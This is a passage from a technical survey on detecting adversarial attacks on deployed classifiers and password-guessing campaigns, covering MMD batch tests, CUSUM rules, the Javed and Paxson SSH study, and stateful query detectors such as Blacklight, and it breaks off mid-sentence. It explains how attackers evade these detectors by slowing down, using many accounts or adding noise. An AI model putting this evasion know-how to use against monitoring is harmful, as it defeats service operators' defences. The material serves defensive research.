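In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how batch size affects the detection rate of an MMD test on features like SAMMD's. When every image in the batch was adversarial, the test caught 91 per cent of batches of 100, 78 per cent of batches of 50 and 59 per cent of batches of 20.

Real batches will usually also contain innocent inputs, which dilute the signal as they do in a sum of suspicion scores. Grosse and colleagues found that innocent inputs weakened their test. SAMMD did much better than competing tests on mixed batches, but no kernel avoids the problem. If a share q of the batch is adversarial, its MMD is only q times that of a fully adversarial batch, so its MMD² is q² times as large. The chance variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to the number of inputs, provided that the trusted sample grows as well, so the batch must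 be about 1/q² times as large to compensate. If the test can detect an attack in a fully adversarial batch of 50, it would need about 5,000 inputs when only one in ten is adversarial.

In *Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples*, Aliyu, van Engelenburg and colleagues (2022) applied the test to messages between a car's electronic controllers. They used adversarial examples to attack a classifier that sorted the messages into normal traffic and three kinds of intrusion. They ran the test separately on each of the four traffic types, with batches of up to 1,000.

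| Attack on the classifier | Classifier's accuracy | Batch needed to detect the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – |
| Gradient, large change | 20% | 50 |
| Gradient, medium change | 18% | 50 to 100 |
| Gradient, smaller change | 18% | Never detected |
| Support vector machine | 21% | 50 |
| Decision tree | 34% | 500 for one traffic type, never for three |
| Saliency | 98% | 50 for two types, 500 for one, never for one |

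The smaller gradient attack did as much damage as the medium one, yet the test never detected it. The saliency attack did no damage, but the test flagged it in batches of 50 for two traffic types. The size of the MMD therefore did not reliably indicate how much damage an attack did.

Combining the traffic types made detection harder. The test then needed 100 examples to detect the medium gradient attack and the support-vector attack, and it missed the saliency and decision-tree attacks altogether. Including innocent messages in the batch weakened the test further. Detection of the support-vector attack began to suffer when just over 10 per cent of the batch was innocent, and detection of the large gradient attack began to suffer at about 40 per cent. Aliyu and colleagues used the code and Gaussian kernel of Grosse and colleagues, so their results do not show how well SAMMD would work in a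 car.

### Batch tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make detection work with smaller batches. Zhou and colleagues point out that MMD mainly detects a shift in the average position of the features, while adversarial images may differ more in how widely their features are spread. Their test, USAD, compares the spread in the batch with the spread in the trusted sample. It also adds random noise to the images and compares how much their features change, since the features of adversarial images tend to change more. A permutation test on the combined result keeps false alarms at the chosen rate.

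On standard image sets, USAD detected nearly every batch of only ten adversarial images, even when the attack changed each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255. It also consistently beat earlier batch tests on batches that mixed adversarial and normal images, with as few as 20 per cent adversarial. The share could be far lower in a service's general traffic, and at 1 per cent an MMD test would need a batch about 10,000 times as large as it would if every input were adversarial. Current tests can therefore expose an account that sends almost only adversarial images, but they would probably miss the same images scattered through general traffic.

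The same approach can work on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes an MMD test for spotting customers who send a language model many queries to copy it, which is a different aim from evasion. The detector converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares batches of embeddings with innocent ones. To set the threshold, the defender measures the MMD between many pairs of innocent batches. This requires neither shuffling the incoming batch nor having seen an attack.

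### What a positive result leaves open

Like an alarm from higher criticism, a positive result does not show which inputs are responsible. If the batch comes from one account, the defender at least knows which account to investigate, but rejecting a batch that mixes many users would block innocent people along with the attacker. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by passing every image in a flagged batch through a denoiser, a model designed to remove adversarial changes, and then classifying the cleaned images. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the alarm to switch on other defences or send the traffic to human reviewers.

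Aliyu and colleagues propose retraining the classifier on the flagged traffic. In their experiment, this raised accuracy on the medium gradient attack from 18 to 97 per cent, but they trained on examples they already knew were adversarial. A defender with a mixed batch would first have to separate the adversarial inputs from the benign ones, which the batch test cannot do.

As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the test checks whether two distributions are equal, so harmless changes can also trigger it. A new phone camera, a school holiday or an influx of customers from another country could all make recent inputs differ from the trusted sample. In Grosse and colleagues' measurements, mirroring the digits raised the MMD to 0.306, slightly more than the 0.281 of a weak gradient attack. Reducing the images' detail by subsampling raised it to 2.159, more than three times the figure for the strong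 gradient attack.

Testing each account separately makes false alarms more likely, because the stated false-positive rate holds only if an innocent batch is like a random draw from the trusted sample, and one customer's inputs rarely are. A zoo that uploads only animal photographs would fail a comparison with general traffic every time. Larger batches don't help, because they also make harmless differences easier to detect. If an ordinary change produces a tenth of an attack's MMD, a test on a batch 100 times as large will detect it about as reliably as the original test detected the attack.

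A defender can allow for ordinary variation by setting the threshold from real innocent batches from different customers and days. Batches drawn at random from a single pool of innocent queries differ only by chance, so they would not be enough. But the more innocent customers vary, the higher the threshold must be, and the more an attack must change the batch before the test detects it.

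## Accumulating evidence over time

A batch test examines one set of inputs and then starts afresh with the next. On a service that runs all year, even a test with a tiny false-positive rate will eventually raise a false alarm, and a campaign too weak to show in any single batch can pass every test. Sequential detection instead carries the evidence forward and raises an alarm as soon as enough has built up.

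### The CUSUM rule

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The defender keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and updates it at every step:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The defender keeps a running total S that can't go below zero. At each step, the defender adds the latest observation x(t), subtracts a fixed allowance k, and raises an alarm if S reaches a threshold h. The observation might be an hourly count of mildly suspicious requests, standardised so that innocent traffic has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In innocent traffic, S tends to fall by k per step, so it keeps returning to zero. S climbs during a campaign that raises the average of x above k. Because S can't go below zero, a quiet month does not offset a later attack.

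The usual choice is k = δ/2, where δ is the expected shift, because the log-likelihood ratio used earlier equals δ(x − δ/2).

A detection rule that runs continuously needs different error measures from a single test. The average time to a false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length, is measured on innocent traffic. The detection delay is the average time from the start of a campaign to the alarm.

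Suppose innocent users send about 100 mildly suspicious requests an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and a campaign adds five an hour. The shift is 0.5, so k is 0.25. Tables from the software company SAS give these averages, in hours:

| Threshold h | Time to a false alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77 | 13 |
| 8 | 737 | 29 |
| 10 | 2,072 | 37 |

With h at 8, the defender gets a false alarm about once a month and detects the campaign in a little over a day, after about 144 probes. Raising h from 8 to 10 adds only eight hours to the detection delay but makes false alarms almost three times rarer. In general, the delay grows in proportion to h, while the time to a false alarm grows exponentially.

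An alarm that fires when any single hour's count is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean would raise false alarms about as often as CUSUM with h at 8, but it would take about 160 hours to detect this campaign. Checking single hours is faster only for sudden bursts. If the campaign added 30 requests an hour, the single-hour alarm would detect it in 2 hours and CUSUM in about 3.5.

A single run can differ greatly from these averages. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows a simulated series whose mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations at step 500, too little to see by eye. CUSUM detected the change 60 steps later, although the average delay at that setting is about 250 steps. With half the threshold, it would have raised a false alarm at step 112.

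The delays in the table assume the worst case, in which the total is at zero when the campaign begins. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given time to a false alarm. Later researchers proved that a slight variant achieves that minimum exactly. These results assume that observations are independent and that the defender knows how the attack will change them. The measure in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) is more realistic for a service that restarts its detector after each false alarm, because it averages the delay for a campaign that begins long after monitoring did.

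### Slow attackers and long memories

An attacker who knows about the counting can slow down, and how well a detector handles this depends on how long it retains evidence. A fixed window totals the counts over a set period, such as a day, then resets. Exponential forgetting keeps one running total but shrinks it slightly at each step, so older counts weigh less. CUSUM has no set period, but a larger k, the amount subtracted at each step, removes weak evidence sooner.

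The next table compares these rules on the same traffic, with every threshold set to allow one false alarm a year. The figures are approximate average delays in days, assuming normally distributed counts.

| Rule | Five extra requests an hour | One extra request an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each hour separately | 58 | 248 |
| Fixed window of one day | 2.9 | 90 |
| Fixed window of 30 days | 18 | 32 |
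| Exponential forgetting, 1% an hour | 2.2 | 27 |
| CUSUM with k = 0.25 | 2.0 | 57 |
| CUSUM with k = 0.05 | 3.5 | 24 |

The daily window performs badly against the slow campaign because it discards the evidence every midnight. The monthly window keeps enough evidence but produces no result until the month ends, so the faster campaign runs for 18 days. For CUSUM with k at 0.25, one extra request an hour is a shift of only 0.1, which is less than k, so the total tends to fall even during the attack and reaches the threshold only through a run of high counts.

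A defender who doesn't know the attacker's pace can run two CUSUMs side by side. If each raises a false alarm once in two years, the pair detects the faster campaign in just over two days and the slow one in about a month.

Slowing down still benefits the attacker. The better-suited CUSUM raises its alarm after about 240 probes at five requests an hour, but after about 580 at one an hour. Xie and colleagues give a lower bound on any rule's detection delay when false alarms are very rare. For a shift in a normal mean, this bound is proportional to 1/δ². Halving the pace therefore makes detection take up to four times as long, so the attacker can send up to twice as many probes. At one request a day, even a full year's total would rise by only 0.4 standard deviations, so keeping a longer history would not help. The defender would need better scores or smaller groups.

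The running total takes little storage. CUSUM and exponential forgetting need one number per stream, no matter how far back their evidence goes, while a 30-day window that moves forward every hour needs 720 hourly counts. But to investigate an alarm about a month-long campaign, the defender must have kept a month of requests or login records, which takes far more space and means holding users' data for longer.

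A long memory also keeps the total high after a harmless burst. If a news story causes a burst that raises the total by 20, CUSUM takes about 80 hours to remove the increase with k at 0.25, and about 400 hours with k at 0.05. With k at 0.05, the burst also puts the total more than halfway to its threshold of 38, so any ordinary fluctuation in the following two weeks is more likely to cause a false alarm.

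A slow rule also needs a very accurate baseline. With k at 0.05, growth of half a per cent in innocent traffic cancels the allowance, and false alarms occur about every two months instead of once a year. The defender therefore has to keep updating the baseline, which gives a patient attacker a chance to shift it (a tactic discussed later).

Evidence kept over time includes innocent mistakes, which do less harm if each event is scored more accurately. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2020) keeps the usual lockout after several wrong passwords in a row and adds a running total that weights each attempt by the popularity of the password tried. A common password, which an attacker would try early, adds a lot, while a user's unusual typo adds almost nothing. In one simulation, this cut the attacker's success rate to 0.05 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under a ten-attempt limit. It also locked out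 only 0.08 per cent of accounts that were not under attack, compared with 4 per cent under a three-attempt limit. Each comparison uses the fixed limit that does worse on that measure, but any fixed limit has to trade one measure against the other.

### Watching many streams

A service usually has many streams to watch, such as one for each server, region or account. A defender can run one CUSUM on their total, or run a CUSUM on each stream and raise an alarm when any of them reaches a threshold. The better choice depends on how many streams the campaign affects.

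This example assumes 100 independent streams of hourly counts, each standardised as before, and allows about one false alarm a month across all of them. The delays are rough averages in hours.

| Campaign | CUSUM on the sum | Highest of 100 CUSUMs |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.1 in all 100 streams | 11 | 160 |
| Shift of 0.5 in ten streams | 29 | 27 |
| Shift of 1.0 in one stream | 260 | 19 |

As with individual scores, the sum is better for thinly spread campaigns and the maximum for concentrated ones. Watching more streams separately requires a higher threshold, which delays detection, but the delay grows slowly with the number of streams. With normally distributed counts, a shift of 1.0 takes about 10 hours to detect with one stream, 19 with 100 and 37 with a million.

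Neither rule suits the middle case well. If the defender knew which ten streams the campaign affected, adding only those would detect it in about 5 hours. A third rule tries to get some of this benefit by adding only the streams that look affected. The defender runs a CUSUM on each stream, ignores totals below a cut-off c, and raises an alarm when the rest add up to enough:

Σ max(0, Sᵢ(t) − c) ≥ H

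where Sᵢ(t) is the total for stream i. This is the sequential counterpart of a top-k sum. It takes longer than 5 hours because it must find the ten streams from noisy data, and its performance depends on c. If c is too low, noise from the innocent streams gets in, and if it is too high, the rule behaves much like the maximum. Because each stream has its own total, the rule also works when the attacker reaches different streams at different times.

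All three rules need someone who can see every stream. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026) describes an attack in which nobody can. The attacker poses as the server and tests password guesses against many users' devices. In ordinary password guessing, the server receives every attempt and can count the failures, but here each device sees only its own failed connections. Even if one device notices the attack and protects itself, the attacker can move on to the others.

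### Password guessing at a national laboratory

By 2008, attackers were spreading password guesses across many computers to break into servers that accept remote logins through SSH, the secure shell protocol. Many such servers ban an address after several failures, so the attackers made only a few attempts from each. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from different addresses. The attacking computers tried usernames in alphabetical order from "aaa", almost perfectly in step. The defender faces the same statistical problem here as in detecting evasion attacks, although password guessing doesn't try to fool a classifier.

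Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for such campaigns in login records from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The records ran from 2005 to 2012 and covered 2,243 servers and 4,364 valid users. Javed and Paxson kept only logins that an attacker could guess, such as those with passwords. They then removed the 7,476 remote computers that had failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour without ever succeeding, since a simple per-host limit would catch those, which left about 500 logins a day.

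To recognise an attack, the researchers first had to know how often honest users fail to log in. This was circular, because they needed to remove slow attackers from the data before they had a way to detect them. As an approximation, they removed every remote computer that had never logged in successfully, a few that almost always failed, and programs that logged in on a schedule. They then counted the failures in each block of 100 consecutive login attempts across the site. Using blocks instead of hours made busy and quiet periods comparable, since 25 failures in 50 attempts are much stronger evidence than 2 in 4. A fast attack also filled the blocks sooner, so it triggered an earlier alarm.

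The failure counts varied more than they would under a binomial distribution, which assumes that every attempt fails independently with the same probability. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability of failure varies from block to block. This makes sense because some people mistype more than others, and someone who has forgotten a password will probably fail again. Blocks averaged 7 failures with a standard deviation of 4.24, compared with 2.55 for a binomial distribution with the same average. The extra variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.018 between attempts in the same block, which is small but nearly triples the variance of the count.

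Their detector was a CUSUM on the number of failures in each block. They aimed to detect ten extra failures per block, so they subtracted the usual 7 and an allowance of 5 from each count. They then used the beta-binomial model to calculate both error measures:

| Threshold | Blocks to a false alarm | Blocks to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 5 |
| 30 | 99,548 | 7 |

They chose 20, which detects an attack of the intended size in about a day, after some 50 guesses. They say an attacker could make up to 45 guesses a day across the whole site undetected. The true limit is probably lower, because the total tends to rise whenever the excess is above 5 per block, or about 25 guesses a day. Attacks between those two rates should still trigger an alarm, but later.

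Javed and Paxson expected two false alarms a year at this threshold, or 16 over the eight-year period. But their table implies one false alarm per 3,720 blocks, which at five blocks a day is one about every two years, or about four in total. On the cleaned data, the detector raised 12, fewer than they expected but three times what the table implies. This may be because the calculation treats successive blocks as independent, while a user's login trouble can continue from one block into the next.

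### From a site-wide alarm to the computers behind it

To trace an alarm to its source, Javed and Paxson first checked whether a single computer had caused it by removing the one with the most failures and running the detector again. If the alarm disappeared, they discarded the episode, which happened about three quarters of the time. They examined the remaining episodes in three steps:

1. They removed attempts from any computer that had previously logged in successfully under the same username, since its user had probably just mistyped the password.
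2. They also removed attempts where the username differed by one character from a name that the computer had used successfully before.
3. Among the remaining computers, they looked for groups that tried the same servers or the same usernames, and dropped those that fitted no substantial group.

They did the third step by hand. Where the shared targets were unclear, they also considered timing, the number of attempts per computer and whether usernames appeared in alphabetical order.

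The detector flagged 99 episodes of apparently coordinated guessing, and the second stage showed that nine were false alarms. In 62 of the 90 real episodes, the attacking computers shared a set of target servers, and in 25 they all tried the administrator's username, "root". The researchers could not identify a common target in the other three. Javed and Paxson attributed the attacks to 9,306 computers, of which they found only 37 to be innocent. The same attackers often stopped and came back, so the researchers combined the episodes into 35 campaigns. Two campaigns broke into an account, and the laboratory had apparently not noticed one of them.

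Some campaigns used many computers, each making few attempts an hour. One in late 2009 used 1,734 computers against five servers, and each computer made fewer than six attempts an hour while it was active. Its timing closely matched that of an attack on decoy servers in Norway, where Hansteen had been recording a slow password-guessing network (*The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned*, 2013). Another campaign used 88 computers to try six usernames, all valid at the laboratory. It appeared in none of the four other datasets that Javed and Paxson checked, so it was probably aimed at the laboratory alone.

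A detector that monitored each server separately would have missed all 35 campaigns. Javed and Paxson acknowledge that counting each remote computer's attempts across the whole site would have caught many of them, but they identify three that neither method would have found. Much of the benefit therefore came from pooling one computer's attempts across many servers, and pooling across many computers was essential only for the quietest campaigns.

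The study can't show what share of attacks the detector caught, because nobody had a complete list of attacks. The researchers also judged false alarms partly by whether the computers shared targets, so they could have counted a coordinated attack with no visible pattern as a false alarm. And an attacker who already has a stolen password may not cause any failed logins. For that case, *Detecting Credential Compromise in Enterprise Networks* (Javed, 2016) presents a separate detector that looks for unusual successful logins and raises two or three alarms a week.

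Distributed guessing later reached a much larger scale. *Mining Threat Intelligence from Billion-scale* (2020) reports 11 billion attack attempts from 4.5 million addresses over 1,000 days on a decoy network that simulated about 65,000 machines. Each address made an average of roughly 2,400 attempts, or about one for every 27 machines, so a defender watching a single machine would see very little of a typical address's activity.

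Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr (2019), in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, instead tried to link the sources by the software they ran. An attacker who controls many computers will probably run the same software on all of them, because maintaining several versions takes more work. Identifying that software can connect computers even when each makes too few attempts to reveal a shared set of targets.

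## Recognising the repeated queries of one attack

The queries in an evasion attack on an image classifier are often so similar that a defender can link them by content alone, even when they come from different accounts or computers.

### Why the queries are near-copies

An attacker who can read a classifier's internals can calculate which small changes to a picture will alter its label, but one who sees only the label has to find those changes by trial and error. In a gradient-estimation attack, the attacker sends many slightly different versions of the current picture and uses the resulting labels to choose the direction of the next small step. In a boundary-following attack, the attacker starts with a picture that already has the desired label and gradually changes it to resemble the picture they want misclassified, keeping only the changes that preserve the label.

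Both attacks need closely spaced queries, because an answer at one point reveals little about how the classifier behaves far away. In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight such attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two ordinary photographs.

An attacker who will accept any mistake doesn't need near-copies. Chen and colleagues point out that their classifier got 8 per cent of ordinary images wrong, so about 13 unrelated pictures would probably be enough to find an error. Their detector also can't detect attacks prepared offline on a different model, so they combined it with a classifier trained to resist them. In one test, this training cut an offline attack's success rate from 74 to 14 per cent, but it also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from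 7.8 to 14.6 per cent.

### Distance to the nearest earlier queries

Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector keeps a separate history for each account and handles a new query in four steps:

1. A small neural network, the similarity encoder, converts the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the k stored queries from the same account whose lists are closest to the new one. Chen and colleagues set k to 50.
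3. It averages the k distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold τ, it reports an attack, clears the history and leaves the service to ban the account. Otherwise it stores the new list and waits for the next query.

In symbols, it reports an attack when

(1/k) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖ < τ

where E is the encoder, x is the new query and the xᵢ are its k nearest neighbours in the history.

The encoder is there because distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of resemblance. A slight rotation or shift changes nearly every pixel, although a person would see the same picture. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of images. Some pairs consisted of a picture and an altered copy of it, for example a rotated, cropped or brightened one, and others consisted of two different pictures. Training minimised

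‖E(x) − E(x⁺)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(y) − E(y⁻)‖²)

The first term pulls a picture x and its altered copy x⁺ together. The second pushes two different pictures, y and y⁻, apart until the distance between them is at least m. The lists also take up much less space than the pictures, and the service doesn't have to keep its users' photographs.

A larger k allows a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, which makes it harder for an attacker to keep queries far enough apart. But the detector can't raise an alarm until it has k queries to compare with. Chen and colleagues chose k = 50 because the threshold hardly rose beyond that point. They set the threshold by treating the whole CIFAR-10 training set as one user's queries, sent in random order, and allowing the detector to flag 0.1 per cent of them. A real customer is likely to upload several pictures of the same thing, so the false-positive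 rate on real accounts could be higher.

Clearing the history after each alarm limits how many alarms the detector can raise. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, applied the same detector to attackers who repurpose someone else's classifier for another task, such as solving the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. In their example with k = 3 and ten queries, the detector must store three queries before it can judge a fourth, so it can raise at most two alarms. In general, Q queries can produce at most Q/(k + 1) alarms, and Zheng and colleagues measure a detector by how close it comes to that maximum.

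The table applies their measure to Chen and colleagues' results. Alarms and queries are averages for each adversarial image that the attacker obtained.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Alarms | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 100% |
| Boundary following | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 100% |
| Gradient estimation, disguised queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 37% |
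| Mostly offline, few close queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 51% |

Against the two standard attacks, the detector raised an alarm about every 51 queries, its maximum rate. Chen and colleagues designed the other two attacks to evade it, but these still triggered dozens of alarms. With plain pixel distance instead of the encoder, the disguised attack would have triggered only 12 alarms rather than 97.

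If each alarm costs the attacker one account, the best attack in the table needs about 97 accounts for one adversarial image. (A later section covers what accounts cost.)

An attacker who uses only one account has to wait for old queries to drop out of the history. Chen and colleagues calculated the time and money this would take for an attacker who always knows when the next query would trigger an alarm. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, the attack takes more than a year. If it keeps each user's last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker must pay for nearly a million queries, which would have cost about $1,500 at the prices of the time, compared with $20 against an undefended service. Storing 100 hours of queries for the busiest possible user would cost the service $0.14 a month.

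### What a ban reveals

The encoder works best if attackers don't know how it measures resemblance. They can't query it directly, so they observe only whether an account survives. Chen and colleagues measured this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the service bans an account at once, an attacker who tries to learn as much as possible from each query gets about 5.6 bits per account. Building a working copy of a neural network usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, so Chen and colleagues expect that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn to fool the encoder this way.

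A service can reveal less by delaying each ban until the account's number of queries reaches a power of two, such as 64, 128 or 256. A user who sends up to about a million queries passes only 21 such points, so the timing of the ban reveals at most 4.4 bits. But an attacker may get up to twice as many queries from each account before losing it, and so may need only half as many accounts.

Chen and colleagues also consider more frequent ban points, each 10 per cent later than the last. The attacker then gains at most 10 per cent more queries per account, and the best attack still needs about 88 accounts instead of 97. However, the upper limit on what a ban reveals rises to 6.7 bits, more than the 5.6 bits they calculate for an immediate ban, so their figures don't establish that this schedule keeps the encoder any safer.

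### Fingerprints in a shared store

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues built, compares each query with recent queries from all users. It has to be much faster than the 2019 detector, which would need about 12 seconds to compare one small picture with a million stored queries. The classifier itself takes 50 milliseconds. Blacklight instead reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

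1. It adds a secret random offset to each colour value and rounds the result down to one of a few levels, 50 brightness units apart. Most tiny changes vanish at this step. Leaving the offset aside, values of 120 and 123 end up at the same level.
2. It lays all the values out in a single row and slides a window along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a window of 20 values has 3,053 positions.
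3. It applies a hash function to each window. This turns the window's contents into a number that nobody can feasibly convert back, and any difference in the contents gives an unrelated number.
4. It keeps the 50 highest numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
5. If more than 25 of them also appear in the fingerprint of any single earlier query, it flags the new query.

Changing one value in the row affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so two near-copies share almost all their hashes, including most of their 50 highest. Two unrelated pictures share hardly any windows, because all 20 rounded values would have to match. Keeping only the highest hashes is an easy way to pick the same random-looking sample of windows from every picture, and an attacker who doesn't know the secret values can't predict which windows it will include.

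The detector looks up fingerprints by their hashes, so a larger store hardly slows it down. With a million fingerprints stored in about 2 gigabytes of memory, checking a CIFAR-10 image took 4 to 8 milliseconds.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each task, they ran the eight attacks on 500 or 1,000 pictures, with up to 100,000 queries per attack. Blacklight detected every attack. It first detected seven of the eight after an average of 2 to 8 queries, and flagged more than 96 per cent of their queries. The original boundary-following attack approaches its target slowly, so its early queries are further apart. Blacklight took 18 to 42 queries to detect it and flagged between 64 and 95 per cent of its queries.

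Blacklight refuses to answer each flagged query but doesn't ban anyone. This leaves the attacker with too few answers to continue, and none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. In a few cases this is weak evidence that the defence works. For example, one gradient-estimation attack on handwritten digits succeeded only 1 per cent of the time even without the defence. But several other attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet succeeded every time without it, so the defence clearly stopped them.

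Refusing single queries harms innocent users less, since they lose one answer instead of an account. But it also lets the attacker learn immediately whether each query was flagged, whereas under the 2019 design the attacker loses an account each time they find this out.

The method also works on text when an attacker keeps most of the wording. In a test on film reviews, Blacklight caught three attacks by their second query and flagged 0.49 per cent of benign inputs. Requests that share a meaning but few words need a different kind of grouping, which the next section covers.

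### Per-account and global stores

Li and colleagues also ran their eight attacks on CIFAR-10 against the 2019 detector, switching to a new account after every ban. The detector flagged only 1 to 2 per cent of the queries, because each new account started with an empty history. The attacks succeeded 85 to 100 per cent of the time, exactly as often as with no defence. An attacker could also avoid bans by spreading the queries across enough accounts that none held 50 of them. Neither use of Sybil accounts gives the attacker an advantage if the detector keeps all accounts' queries in one global store.

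A global store is more prone to false matches, because it compares each user's queries with those of thousands of strangers. Suppose two unrelated innocent pictures have a one-in-a-million chance of looking like near-copies. A picture then has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false match when compared with 1,000 stored queries, and a 63 per cent chance when compared with a million. A global store therefore needs a much stricter test of similarity.

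Li and colleagues saw this when they tried a common image hash that people use to find edited copies of a picture. It flagged more than 10 per cent of innocent photographs from the website Flickr and 67 per cent of innocent video frames. Blacklight's fingerprints are far more sensitive to small differences, and they produced far fewer false matches:

| Innocent images | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| One million ImageNet photographs | 0.37% |
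| Flickr photographs found with the same keyword (average of 20 keywords) | 0.37% |
| Frames from videos of celebrities | 1.74% |

The Flickr figure varied from 0.03 per cent for "fly" to 1.01 per cent for "snail", with 80,000 photographs for each keyword.

Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the Flickr photographs and the video frames before testing. Real users do send the same file twice, and thousands of them may send the same popular picture. Blacklight would flag every repeat because the fingerprints would be identical. With the duplicates left in, it would flag about 1.7 per cent of the Flickr photographs and 7.3 per cent of the video frames. A service could reasonably exempt exact repeats, because sending an identical picture again normally tells an attacker nothing new, but it couldn't so easily exempt successive frames of a video.

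Two accounts whose queries match in a global store may still belong to different people, like the two phishers who blurred the same logo. Refusing to answer a query because of a match may be acceptable, but banning both accounts would be much harder to justify.

A service eventually has to clear both kinds of store. Li and colleagues assume that it would clear Blacklight's every day or two. If it did so daily, an attacker who stopped after each refusal and resumed after the next clearing would need about three years to finish even the fastest successful attack in their test.

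A store that holds a fixed number of queries keeps each one for less time on a busy service. The last 50 queries may cover days of a single account's activity, but only about four seconds on a global store that receives a million queries a day. An attacker could then slow down so that each query is dropped from the store before the next one arrives.

Eykholt and colleagues (2024) report that some simple detection techniques can stop existing attacks at the outset, though they caution that these may not suit every application. They argue that every attacker has to explore a model before exploiting it, and that this exploration looks very different from ordinary use.

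### What it costs to spread queries out

Attackers can make their queries less alike, and defenders can respond by flagging looser matches. Hooda and colleagues analysed this contest in 2023, using a model in which the attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each of a picture's d values. A feature extractor, such as a similarity encoder, converts every query into features, and the detector flags a query if its features lie within a distance τ of an earlier query's. The extractor multiplies the distance between any two pictures by at least K_L and at most K_U.

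If α_fp is the chance that the detector mistakes two innocent pictures for near-copies, and M is the average distance between innocent pictures, the detection rate α_det for the attacker's noisy query satisfies

α_det ≤ γ(d/2, R²/2β²) / Γ(d/2), where R = (K_U/K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp)

Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version, but the right-hand side has a simple meaning. It is the probability that the attacker's noise, measured as a distance, is no longer than R. The proof takes three steps:

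1. The extractor stretches every distance by at least K_L, so the detector can catch the noisy query only if the noise is no longer than τ/K_L.
2. Two innocent pictures closer together than τ/K_U always cause a false positive. If the false-positive rate is to stay at α_fp, at least a share 1 − α_fp of innocent pairs must be further apart than that. Since their average distance is M, τ can't exceed K_U·M/(1 − α_fp).
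3. Putting this largest possible τ into the first step gives R.

More noise lowers the ceiling on detection and accepting more false positives raises it, but the formula gives little indication of how large these effects are in practice. Raising the false-positive rate from 0 to 1 per cent of innocent pairs lengthens R by only 1 per cent. The ceiling stays close to 100 per cent until the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures, when the original would be hard to recognise, but real detectors start to fail at much lower noise levels.

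Hooda and colleagues measured false positives on up to a million images for Blacklight and for PIHA, a detector that compares coarse patterns of colour. For both, catching more noisy queries always meant flagging more innocent ones, and this trade-off got worse as the noise increased. On ImageNet, both performed poorly once the noise level β rose above 0.01, or about 1 per cent of the brightness range.

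The attacker pays for the extra noise too. A gradient-estimation attack uses nearby queries to work out which way to move, and answers from further away are less informative about the classifier's behaviour at the current picture. Hooda and colleagues give a formula for this as well. They claim that the estimated gradient has nearly the right size, to within a fraction ε, with probability at least

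1 − 2·exp(−k − (1 + ε)/2β²)

where k is here the number of noisy queries. This guarantee weakens as β grows, but the formula can't be right as it stands. With one query and β at 0.01, it makes a good estimate practically certain, although under their own definitions the estimate would typically be about a hundredth of the right size. The proof limits only how often the estimate is too large and overlooks estimates that are too small.

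Experiments by Hooda and colleagues support the idea, even if the formula doesn't. When they altered images in directions estimated with more noise, the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, rose less. An attacker who spreads the queries out is therefore harder to detect but learns less from each answer.

### Using the order of the answers

Adaptive attackers regained high success rates against these defences in 2023. Defenders can respond by loosening the similarity test, but innocent near-copies, such as security-camera stills, then cause many more false alarms. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang proposed a detector that starts with a loose similarity test and then removes false alarms by looking at how the classifier's answers change over time.

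The similarity phase works much like Blacklight, but it rounds more coarsely and draws fingerprints from windows spread more widely over the picture. It also rounds some values up or down at random. Lee and colleagues added this randomness because a fast fingerprint only approximates the resemblance the defender cares about, and an attacker may find near-copies whose fingerprints differ. The detector collects queries that resemble each other into a sequence and passes it on once it contains at least 15 queries.

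The second phase uses the classifier's confidence scores, the probabilities it gives each possible label. The detector takes the label the classifier gave the first query and tracks the confidence in that label through the sequence. In an attack, each query builds on the answers to earlier ones, so the confidence tends to drift, for example from 0.95 to 0.93, 0.90 and 0.86. Lee and colleagues expect the confidence to vary without a pattern in a series of innocent stills.

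To tell the two apart, they use the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones:

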